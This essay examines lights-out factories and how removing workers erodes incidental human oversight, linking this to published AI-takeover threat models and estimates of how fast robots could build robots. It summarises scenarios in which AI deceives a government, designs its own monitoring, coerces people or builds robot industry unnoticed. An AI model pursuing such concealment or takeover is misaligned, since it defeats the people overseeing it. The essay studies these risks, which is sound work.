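# Lights-out manufacturing and the loss of incidental human oversight

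## Factories without workers and what people on site notice

Lights-out manufacturing is production that runs for a stretch of time with no workers on the factory floor. The name comes from the lighting, which machines do not need. A lights-out plant, or dark factory, can be a whole factory or part of one. Most such plants do repetitive work, such as cutting metal or moulding plastic gears, though a few use robots to make robots. Manufacturers have mostly treated the idea as a matter of cost, but it also bears on arguments about AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against human wishes. People who work in a plant see, hear and smell things that nobody asked them to look for, and a plant without workers loses that informal check.

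### From one machine to a whole site

Definitions of lights-out manufacturing differ on how much human involvement they allow. Siemens, in *Lights-out factory*, describes a plant with no human intervention on site, while a guide from IMTS, a manufacturing trade show, requires only minimal intervention. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) uses the simplest test, which is whether the plant keeps producing when no one is on the floor. That test is the useful one here because it depends on whether a person is there to notice anything. By this test, a small shop that leaves its machines cutting steel overnight is lights-out, while a heavily automated car line with technicians walking beside it is not.

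The smallest lights-out operations are single machining cells, with one or two machine tools fed by a robot or a rack. Michigan Public's *Lights-Out Machining* (2011) describes a shop owner whose phone alerted him on a Lake Michigan beach that a machine had stopped. He could look at it through a camera, log in, diagnose the fault and reload the program remotely, but someone still had to go in to press start.

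Other firms set aside a shift or a building for unattended work. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes a Rhode Island stamping company that left its second shift, from 3 p.m. to 10.30 p.m., entirely to machines, and a Connecticut maker of plastic gears that put up a separate building for them. Some whole sites have no production staff. The same article covers small plants that pipe industrial gas into a neighbouring steel mill or factory. One operator monitored several of them from home and drove out only when a fault could not be cleared from the computer. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu and Hong (2026) describe a visit to an ore-processing plant that staff run from a control centre two kilometres away.

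Most firms keep lights-out production small. IMTS says the typical effort is at the level of a cell, and Siemens recommends a "lights-sparse" floor, where only some areas run without people. Siemens sells the software and IMTS sells exhibition space, so neither has a reason to play down the idea. Product variety limits unattended operation. Singh writes that a cell making one part for weeks can run overnight unattended, but a change in the product mix or one fixture drifting out of tolerance can disrupt it.

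Some plants are hard to place on this scale. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (Zou, 2026), also written for Xinhua, describes a workshop in Shenyang where more than ten large machines run in near-darkness while a night inspector watches their readings in a side room. No one is on the floor, but the inspector may still hear a crash or smell smoke through the wall, which an operator two kilometres away would not.

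Lights-out manufacturing dates back to at least the mid-1960s, when Polaroid opened a plant in Massachusetts that assembled film packs without anyone touching them, according to the trade magazine ASSEMBLY's *Man vs. Machine*. Hopes grew in the 1980s, when numerical control, which lets a machine tool follow a stored program, seemed to make nonstop production possible. IBM built a lights-out plant in Texas, and some of its managers imagined assembling computer printers with no people at all. High costs and immature sensors stalled most of these projects. An IBM manager later told The Wall Street Journal that removing the last person "cost a ton of money", and that the company gained more by designing products that were easier to assemble. By 2002 the newspaper was reporting a more modest revival in moulding and stamping shops, helped by more reliable machines and internet links to supervisors.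 For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed managers and engineers at nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy, and almost none of them expected fully automated factories in the near future. Since then, cheaper instruments, faster factory networks and machine learning have revived the goal, and the Shenyang company alone has converted three workshops.

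### The layers of control

The lowest level of an automated plant consists of sensors and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, such as a motor's temperature, and an actuator, such as a valve or a switch, changes something in the process. A controller, often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller, compares the measurement with a target value and sends the actuator a correction. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment. The loop repeats for as long as the process runs, and each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. A small assembly line can run on such controllers alone, generally without a central screen for anyone to watch.

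Larger plants add supervisory software, which collects readings from a whole line, displays them, raises alarms and lets an operator change the targets. Above that, production software assigns jobs to machines and records what each machine made. At the top, business systems track orders, stock and purchases. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), maps the uses of AI onto these layers. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers, where they flag odd readings or forecast wear. Large language models typically work among the business systems, on data that the plant exports. The agencies advise owners to limit any AI that controls equipment without a person in the loop, but this advice is not binding.

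Where a process could kill people, engineers usually add a safety shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Such systems are typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants. Designers traditionally kept them physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern versions exchange data with the control system. This gives operators more information but reduces the separation.

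A remote operations centre is a control room away from the plant where a few people monitor and adjust one or more sites. In one layout that NIST describes, the centre's server requests readings from the equipment at fixed intervals, such as every five seconds or every minute, and also receives urgent alarms. The gas company's operator at home did the same job on a smaller scale. In both cases, the operator works from what the sensors measure and the software reports. If a sensor is missing, the operator may not know that there is a gap in the information. If the software is wrong or somebody has tampered with it, the screen is wrong too.

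Factory software is often less capable than the phrase "dark factory" suggests. Many firms say they have a digital twin, a live computer model of the plant that can predict failures and act on them. Singh writes that many of these are actually dashboards that cannot act on the equipment. Plants that rely on such dashboards still need someone to read them.

### What a person notices on an ordinary shift

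Formal monitoring consists of checks that somebody designed in advance, such as sensors, alarms, cameras, audits and inspections. Incidental oversight is noticing and reporting by people who are on site for some other reason. A person can do both. An inspector who walks the floor with a checklist is doing formal monitoring, but stopping because the floor feels sticky is incidental oversight if the checklist doesn't cover that.

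In a hypothetical plant that machines pump housings, a forklift driver arrives at six and smells hot insulation near an electrical cabinet. The cabinet's temperature sensor shows a normal reading because the failing cable is at the other end. Around ten, a fitter on the way to another job hears a spindle that sounds wrong. After lunch, a cleaner looks in a bin and finds a part unlike anything the plant makes. Late in the day, a lorry arrives with drums of solvent, and the storeman can't find an order for them.

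Better instruments would catch the smell and the noise. The firm could fit more temperature sensors, or put a vibration sensor on the spindle and set a sensible limit. The strange part is harder to catch, because an inspection camera compares a part with the drawing for that job and passes it if they match, whatever the part is for. Similarly, warehouse software would stop a delivery of solvent that had no order behind it, but would accept the drums if somebody had entered an order, even in a plant that has no use for solvent. The cleaner and the storeman know roughly what the plant does, so they notice that the part and the solvent don't belong there. For anyone worried about a plant making things its owners never approved, noticing this matters more than noticing a hot cable.

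Working systems also depend on what their designers foresaw. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) describes a robot cell that takes batteries apart and works alone as long as it meets preset criteria for confidence and safety. When it cannot remove a corroded or broken screw, it pauses until a remote operator steps in. The formal monitoring works in this case because the engineers anticipated the fault. Wu and Hong report that software in the Shenyang workshop checks camera images for open flames and people smoking. It can raise an alarm faster than a passer-by, but it does not check for a sticky floor.

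A fault the designers did not anticipate can be expensive when no one is there to notice it. A Rhode Island engineering professor told The Wall Street Journal about a small machine shop that had run lights-out successfully for a while before taking an order in a costly alloy. One night a die, the tool that bends the metal, broke. Almost anyone in the building would have heard it, but the machine had no means of reporting that kind of breakdown. The staff came in to find things all over the floor, and the quarter's profit was gone. This is one man's recollection of one shop, but the mechanism is simple and plausible.

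A person's senses also have the advantage of not passing through the plant's network. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors, such as vibration readings, temperature readings and human senses. They also warn that staff who rely too heavily on an AI system may miss safety-critical information when the system misses it. Somebody standing next to a motor can feel that it is hot even when the screen shows it as cool, while an operator in a remote centre has only the screen or, at best, a second instrument on the same network.

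Incidental oversight is still unreliable. Because it is nobody's job, nobody can say how much of the plant it covers. People get used to smells, assume a colleague has already reported a noise, or mention it to a supervisor who forgets. They can also hide faults by working around them. The owner of the Connecticut gear company kept his unattended machines in a separate building partly because he did not want people fiddling with them. In his experience, workers find ways to keep a faulty process going, and he preferred to find a stopped machine in the morning and work out the root cause. His complaint is fair, especially for slow faults, because workers' adjustments can hide the symptoms for months.

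A manager at a consumer goods manufacturer, however, told Sanneman and colleagues that improvement stops in a lights-out factory because "line workers are continuously telling us how processes can be made better". This was one manager talking about efficiency, so the remark is weak evidence about leaks or wrongdoing. It does suggest that line workers regularly offer observations nobody asked for, and that at least one large firm would miss those observations.

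### Labour, refusal and noticing

Human presence gives a plant three things, and they need separating because automation removes them at different speeds.

Whoever controls a plant depends on people turning up as long as any of the work there needs human labour. The companies that Sanneman and colleagues visited still used people to move material between cells, clean machines, do maintenance and trace faults. In some lights-out cells, according to IMTS, human work has shrunk to a weekly or monthly visit to change tools or restock material.

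Workers can also stop the line, walk out or refuse to run a job, and the threat of this limits what an owner, or anyone else giving the orders, can have the plant make. Each restart in the Michigan shop needed a person willing to press the start button, which gave workers a chance to refuse, though nobody there thought of it that way.

The last is noticing, the main subject of what follows. It requires less than the other two. A cleaner or a visiting electrician may add nothing to the day's output and have no authority to stop anything, but still walk past every machine in the building. A remote operator has real power to refuse, because they can leave a stopped plant stopped, but they notice little beyond what the instruments report. So a company could automate all of its production labour and keep most of its incidental oversight if it went on paying people to be around. It has little commercial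 reason to. A company can see lost labour in its output and a refusal in the dispute it causes, but it has no record of the things somebody would have noticed.

The longer a plant stays empty, the more is likely to go unnoticed. Running a cell unattended overnight mostly delays discovery, since the day shift finds the smell, the scrap or the odd part a few hours late, though that can be long enough for damage to occur. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act on the physical world, notes that a simulation can often restart from a saved state, while a chemical spill or damage to a component may be irreversible. At a site that runs for weeks without a visit, the evidence may be gone before anyone arrives, and if the few people who do visit come only to swap a tool or fill a hopper, they may never learn what the place normally looks like.

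## Arguments about AI takeover that depend on physical production

For most firms, the price of an empty plant is a fault or a spill that somebody finds late. Writers on AI takeover have a larger cost in mind. AI systems that tried to take control of the world would need chips, electricity and machines that can build and repair things, and all of these still depend on human work. Pieced together from several authors, the argument runs as follows:

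1. AI systems, and people who would use AI to seize power, depend on human labour, and this limits what they can do.
2. Automation replaces the labour and so ends the dependence.
3. Automation also removes people who could refuse to take part.
4. It removes people who could notice what was going on and report it.
5. Preparations for a takeover could therefore go further before anyone reacts.

Most of the papers discuss labour in general and say little about factories. They offer a good deal of support for the premise about dependence on human labour, but very little for the premise about workers noticing.

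### Dependence on human labour

In a January 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips just to keep running. Growth would also require them to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and new power stations. Her definition covers deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run a power station does not count while people still run it.

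Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everybody before reaching it would also destroy themselves. The first premise is therefore very strong for extinction but weaker for takeover, because she accepts that AI systems might control the world while people still did some of the essential physical work.

The dependence could also fade gradually. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra describes three thresholds for any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines could produce at least some output without people. At parity, losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. She writes that removing all the humans from any major sector today would cut its output by 100%. This is true of existing lights-out plants too, because people still have to restart and maintain them.

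Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how firms might cross these thresholds together. In this scenario, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls the result a "production web". Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and the web no longer needs anything from companies outside it. It keeps producing until it has used up resources that people need to live.

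Critch blames competition for this outcome, not a plan by any single AI. He tells the story several ways to show that the order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs makes little difference. The story is weakest on the firms' motives. If each company's software served its shareholders well, it should warn them that they were heading for disaster, and the story does not fully explain why that warning would never come or would fail.

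*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the first premise to whole economies and states. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because the institutions need their work. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to look after its citizens. States that depend on oil revenue already show something of this pattern. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. This assumption is especially doubtful for physical work, where progress also depends on hardware and construction.

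AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, describes a more abrupt version. In one of its two endings, the US government uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build large numbers of robots, unaware that the AI is deceiving it. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The AI kills everyone only once it has enough robots to continue without people. Until then, its need for human labour gives people some protection, even as they build the robots that will replace them.

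### How long the dependence could last

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and she had written in her January essay that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

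Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly in the physical world even when they work. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He guesses that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held the robots back, and doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

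Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot that runs for an hour or two and breaks after a few days cannot compete with a human body that works for decades. Even after a good prototype exists, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to deploy 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, and better AI could make those robots far more useful. If production of capable robots were doubling every year, she would extrapolate the trend, as forecasters do for solar panels and batteries. Lee accepts such extrapolation for manufacturing costs but not for reliability. He says that Waymo's driverless-car software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years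 ago, but that predicting how long the remaining errors would take to fix proved very hard.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, restarting production might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the settings that keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of knowledge, since chip production cannot keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

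Lee has the better evidence about hardware, because his examples are products with a track record. But much of that record dates from when AI was weaker, and Cotra expects AI to get stronger. At least one other forecast is also short. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports Cotra's median for parity in AI production as mid-2032. It gives late 2034 for its own, broader milestone, which requires fully autonomous manufacturing and also covers the ability to win wars.

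The disagreement matters less for incidental oversight, which can decline with every job that goes, even though a plant depends on people until the last necessary task is automated. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts over or repairing a machine. A plant organised that way can't run for long without its few workers, but it has already lost most of the people who used to walk past the machines. An individual plant could therefore lose nearly all its informal observers decades before AI became self-sufficient.

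### Refusal

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people lose the power to refuse. A union's threat to strike is weaker when the employer can replace its workers with AI, and an industry that people won't work in on principle can use machines instead. Soldiers and police can also disobey orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but a government with automated forces would have much less to fear from either.

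People's refusal to follow orders is central to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few human supporters. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and a large workforce, and the report regards people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check throughout history. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of these people, which would remove that check. The report is about coups led by humans, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to an AI acting for itself, which would also need soldiers and workers, or machines in their place.

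Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that workers could also slow AI through political action. If job losses were sudden and widespread, they write, labour movements could be provoked into forcing an international ban on advanced AI research. The losses would have to come quickly, because otherwise workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments could calm them with small concessions. They suggest that letting automation speed up for a time might help, though they concede that this is ethically dubious.

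Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that the backlash would come too late, because AI could become dangerous well before companies had deployed it widely. They reply that investors will pay for more powerful systems only if earlier ones make money, so job losses should come first. This reply is more convincing for office work, which software can take over as soon as a company sells it, than for factory work, where replacing people also requires robots. An AI company could make large profits from software while most factory workers still had their jobs and little reason to protest.

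### Noticing

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Noticing a problem is part of sensing, and refusal is part of intervening. People could keep every legal and physical means of stopping a plant and still have no reason to use them if nobody told them something was wrong.

Forethought's report states the fourth premise most clearly. Building a serious military force today is slow and takes many people, which, according to the report, makes secrecy "virtually impossible". Somebody would notice a private army and stop it long before it could threaten a national one. If AI could do both the design and the manufacturing, the project might need no human workers and so have no potential whistleblowers.

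This argument is plausible, but it relies on the general claim that military build-ups are visible and includes no check of that claim against past secret programmes. It also concerns people who work on the project itself and would know, or could guess, what it was for. A cleaner or a visiting electrician knows much less. In Forethought's example, a company first openly builds a huge base of factories and robots. Its chief executive orders the robots to make weapons only when the government tries to break the company up. Workers on site might notice the weapons production, but for most of the build-up they would have nothing improper to report.

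AI 2027 raises a different difficulty, that people can notice a problem and still not stop it. Researchers at a fictional AI company find signs that their most advanced system is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to The New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an oversight committee. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The later robot build-up is government policy, so a factory worker who noticed it would have seen the same thing as everybody else.

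The other authors say less about noticing, and where they mention it they do not mean workers on a factory floor.

| Work | Dependence on labour | Refusal | Noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Central to the argument | Little | Observers could watch for AI systems taking steps towards self-sufficiency |
| AI 2027 | The AI needs enough robots before it can do without people | Little | Researchers and a whistleblower at the AI company |
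| Critch | Ends once automated firms supply one another | Little | Regulators and company boards lose track |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Keeps economies and states responsive to people | Strikes, soldiers, police | Asks whether society as a whole would notice and act |
| Forethought | Limits anyone trying to seize power | Soldiers, officials, workers | People working on a secret military build-up |
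| Sterri and Skjelbred | Gives workers political strength | Mass protest for a ban | Nothing |

The claim that a plant loses a useful safeguard when its cleaners and fitters go therefore extends Forethought's argument. None of these authors makes the claim directly.

### How much difference headcount makes

An invented example shows the kind of assumptions the claim would need. Suppose each worker in a plant has a 0.2% chance per month of noticing and reporting a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* workers reports it in a given month is 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ, which is about 63% with 500 workers and about 2% with nine.

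The gap matters more the longer the problem lasts. Over a year, the 500 workers are almost certain to report it, while the nine have about a 19% chance. The average wait for a first report is about a month and a half with 500 workers and nearly five years with nine. To match the 500, each of the nine would need a 10.5% chance of reporting the problem each month, more than fifty times an ordinary worker's chance.

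These results assume that workers notice problems independently, which they don't if they all rely on one screen. Suppose the screen shows only one problem in ten, and each person has a 2% monthly chance of spotting a problem that appears there, which keeps the average at 0.2%. Among 500 people, somebody almost always catches a problem that is on the screen, but nobody catches the rest. Most of the benefit of having 500 people came from their looking at different things, so their overall chance of catching a problem falls from 63% to 10%, and waiting a year doesn't raise it. For the nine, the chance barely changes, going from 1.8% to 1.7%.

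Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes a similar effect in groups of AI agents. Agents with a common weakness can all fail at once, and a human supervisor may mistake their agreement for evidence that the result was well checked. Five hundred people who see a normal reading on the same display would be just as reassuring, but they could all be wrong if the display is.

Narrow knowledge has a similar effect. If the 500 workers are divided into fifty teams of ten, each familiar only with its own part of the job, only ten people can notice a problem that shows up in just one part. The monthly chance that one of them does is 2%, about the same as for nine technicians who know the whole plant. Some problems can be recognized only by combining what two teams have seen. The chance that both teams notice their half in the same month is about 0.04%, and they would still have to talk to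 each other. Staffing gave little protection at a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for a secret nuclear programme.

The example also leaves out what happens after a report. If managers dismissed half of them, the 500 workers' chance of getting a useful report through would drop from 63% to 39%. Nobody knows whether 0.2% is close to right, either. It is surely far too low for a burst pipe, and it could be far too high for a plant quietly making something its owners never approved. Still, the arithmetic suggests that automation removes the most oversight in plants where many people move around, see different things and know what the plant is supposed to make. A firm that replaced 500 people at identical terminals would lose much less oversight.

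### Objections and replies

Some critics would say that physical production is the wrong focus, because AI could take control while people still did the manual work. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour. Cotra accepts this possibility and adds that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. This weakens any argument that the world is safe until robots can do everything. It is less of a problem for the argument that human workers might notice a takeover, because a takeover that still relied on workers would leave them in a position to see something and object. But it means that keeping people in factories could not be enough on its own to prevent one.

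But those workers might not understand what they were seeing. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population maintained by a thousand unskilled people who wear head cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thought something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubted that people would accept it. He also thought it would take tens of millions of people, because places such as a mine in Chile, telephone poles and crawl spaces all need workers nearby. Cotra guessed that today's AI also needs tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track the figure. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough for a takeover.

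People who took instructions through an earpiece could still smell burning insulation, but they might never learn enough about the plant to recognise a part that didn't belong. If Lee is right about the numbers, there would at least be many of them in many places, and they could tell each other what they had noticed. The objection is still serious, because the number of people on site is a poor measure of oversight unless they also know what the site is for.

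Engineers might object instead that sensors can detect far more than workers did. Sensors run all night and can pick up a vibration or a trace of gas that no person would notice. In the invented plant, monitoring would make up for the 491 missing workers if it independently caught about 63% of problems each month. That seems easy to achieve for overheating motors and common leaks.

Formal monitoring is harder to design for problems that nobody foresaw. Chin and colleagues list several ways in which sensing can fail, including distorted readings, too little detail, and indicators that change only after the damage is done. Monitoring may also lack independence. In AI 2027, the AI has designed much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. Formal monitoring can replace a worker's second opinion only if the readings go to somebody who can interpret them without relying on the plant's own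 software. If they do, sensors may well be better than passers-by at catching physical faults, though not at spotting parts that the plant shouldn't be making.

The last objection is that a factory with no workers still depends on people at other firms, who buy its products, supply its electricity and handle its deliveries. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, argues that an AI building conventional robots would be visible and open to attack before it had finished, because the robots and their factories would have to grow to a size comparable with the world economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics also point to regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Each of these delays gives outsiders more time to react.

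Critch's production web is one reply to the argument that companies need human customers, because its companies buy from and sell to each other. In AI 2027, only a few niche industries run by people still trade with the robot economy by 2029. Consumer spending is around 70% of US output today, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could come to control a growing share of what the economy buys. If all of that happened, the need for human customers would no longer be a constraint.

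But each of these replies assumes automation across whole supply chains, and a dark factory today still depends on firms with many human workers. The objection is a good one until that changes, but it would weaken sharply in an industrial explosion, in which robot factories rapidly build more and better robot factories. Even now, outsiders can learn only a limited amount about a plant. An electricity company knows how much power it uses, and a lorry driver knows what they delivered, but neither has much reason to ask what the plant is making.

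## Estimates of how fast robots could build robots

In an industrial explosion, robots could build a great deal before anybody noticed a problem. The amount depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of robots, or their yearly output, takes to double. In the invented example above, nine people took nearly five years on average to report something. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about 25 times as many by then.

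Two studies have tried to estimate how fast robot production could grow. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, examines how fast robots could multiply if they built one another without human help. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, examines how fast factories with human staff could raise production if robots suddenly became very useful.

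### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers. People would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and AI systems would monitor their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar allow a factor of two for bringing average workers closer to the best, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. Multiplied together, these give twelve, which they round to about ten times today's physical output. Factories would then hold more people than they do now, but those people might understand as little of the plant as Cotra and Lee's workers with earpieces.

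Robots would then gradually take over physical work until they could do all of it, including making more robots. A set of factories would make the robots collectively, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would copy itself. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines would build things faster than large ones can, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals. The doubling time of about a year that people usually take from the note applies to the robot factories.

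### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Both of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates assume today's machinery and an unlimited supply of cheap AI to run it.

One starts from US manufacturing as a whole. It compares the value of the sector's buildings and equipment with its value added, which is what factories earn from sales minus what they spend on materials and services. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, it can replace itself in a year. Davidson and Hadshar give figures for 2022 of $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both should be in trillions. The bureau's data show value added of $2.668 trillion, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing, and fixed assets of $5.464 trillion, in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The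 slip doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are out by the same factor of a thousand:

5.464 ÷ 2.668 ≈ 2.05 years

The note's summary table also inverts this ratio, with value added in the numerator, though the worked example has it correct.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. But factories without workers could run day and night, which they think would more than offset the omitted labour. Control by very capable AI might also cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

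Most of the improvement on two years comes from that last factor, which is a judgement based on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average ones. No one has measured what AI control would add. The average for all manufacturing is also a crude guide to machines that make machines, because it includes industries that don't make them. Chemical producers, for example, held 27% of the sector's capital in 2022, according to CEIC's figures. On the other hand, two years is the time a factory takes to pay for itself once. If the factories reinvested continuously, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years (2.05 × ln 2), before allowing for wear.

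The other estimate asks how long a humanoid, a robot with roughly human shape, would take to earn the cost of building another.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly pay of a US manual worker | $40,000 |
| Working day and night (× 3) | $120,000 |
| Twice as productive as the average worker (× 2) | $240,000 |
| Cost of making one humanoid | $100,000 |
| Time to earn that cost (100,000 ÷ 240,000) | 0.42 years, or 5 months |

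Davidson and Hadshar explain that five months is too short a doubling time. The $100,000 price of a robot covers only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, new factories would have to recover their cost within a year, making the factory's part of the price ten times higher. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times higher. They write that a robot does six times as much work in two years as in five months, enough to cover this increase. The correct figure is 4.8 times, which would fall just short if the factory were the robot's whole cost. Since the factory is only part of the cost, two years still looks feasible.

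Fast construction also costs more. New factories now take one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would require building them in weeks. These two corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that half of a robot's cost is for human thinking that AI could do almost for free, which brings the estimate back down to about a year or less. They trust this method less than the one based on manufacturing.

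The paper's main text puts the doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

The doubling time would also shrink as makers learned from experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole. If this pattern held exactly at three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take eighteen months, and a billionfold increase would take about six years in all. They think the Earth's energy supply leaves room for roughly that large an increase in humanoids. They cite fruit flies and rats as evidence that doubling in days or weeks is physically possible. But fruit flies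 don't have to build power stations and chip factories to breed, and Davidson and Hadshar concede that growth would slow if other kinds of capital did not become cheaper along with the robots.

### A check against the whole economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed version of the manufacturing estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, steel mills buy ore and electricity, machine makers buy steel, and builders buy both steel and machines. He adds data on the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

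The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a doubling time of 1.1 years if labour costs nothing. Including a cost of $30,000 per robot, plus computing, raises it to 1.2 years, and multiplying those costs by ten raises it to 2.1 years. A fuller case adds more expensive mining and energy and construction delays, but assumes every plant runs around the clock, and also gives 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, as they surely would, the figure is about 2.2 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar number with a toy example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If automated factories can copy themselves in two years but use only three quarters of their capacity to do so, their number doubles every two and a half years.

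Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their manufacturing method. His calculation does deal with the chemical works, though, since it finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while making robots accounts for only 1.4%. The process would therefore consist mainly of machines putting up factories and making metal and other machines, so "robots building robots" is a misleading name for it.

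Today's economy has a very different mix, and changing it would take time. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation, and two more to double again. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips would delay everything, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, but he had not looked at them in detail, so he has not yet refuted the objection. He also thinks growth could be faster than his main estimate. When he lets producers change methods designed around human workers, later in the paper, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

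All these figures depend on full automation. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Few skeptics of an industrial explosion dispute that conclusion. Lee instead doubts, because of problems with hands, batteries and repairs, that machines will be able to do all the work, and an input-output table can't show whether they will.

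### What factories with human staff could make

Denain and Rivière start from current production and suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand nearly unlimited. They leave out robots building robots almost entirely, because they think this would matter only after many capable robots were already at work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories.

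| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million a central estimate |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years | no final projection |
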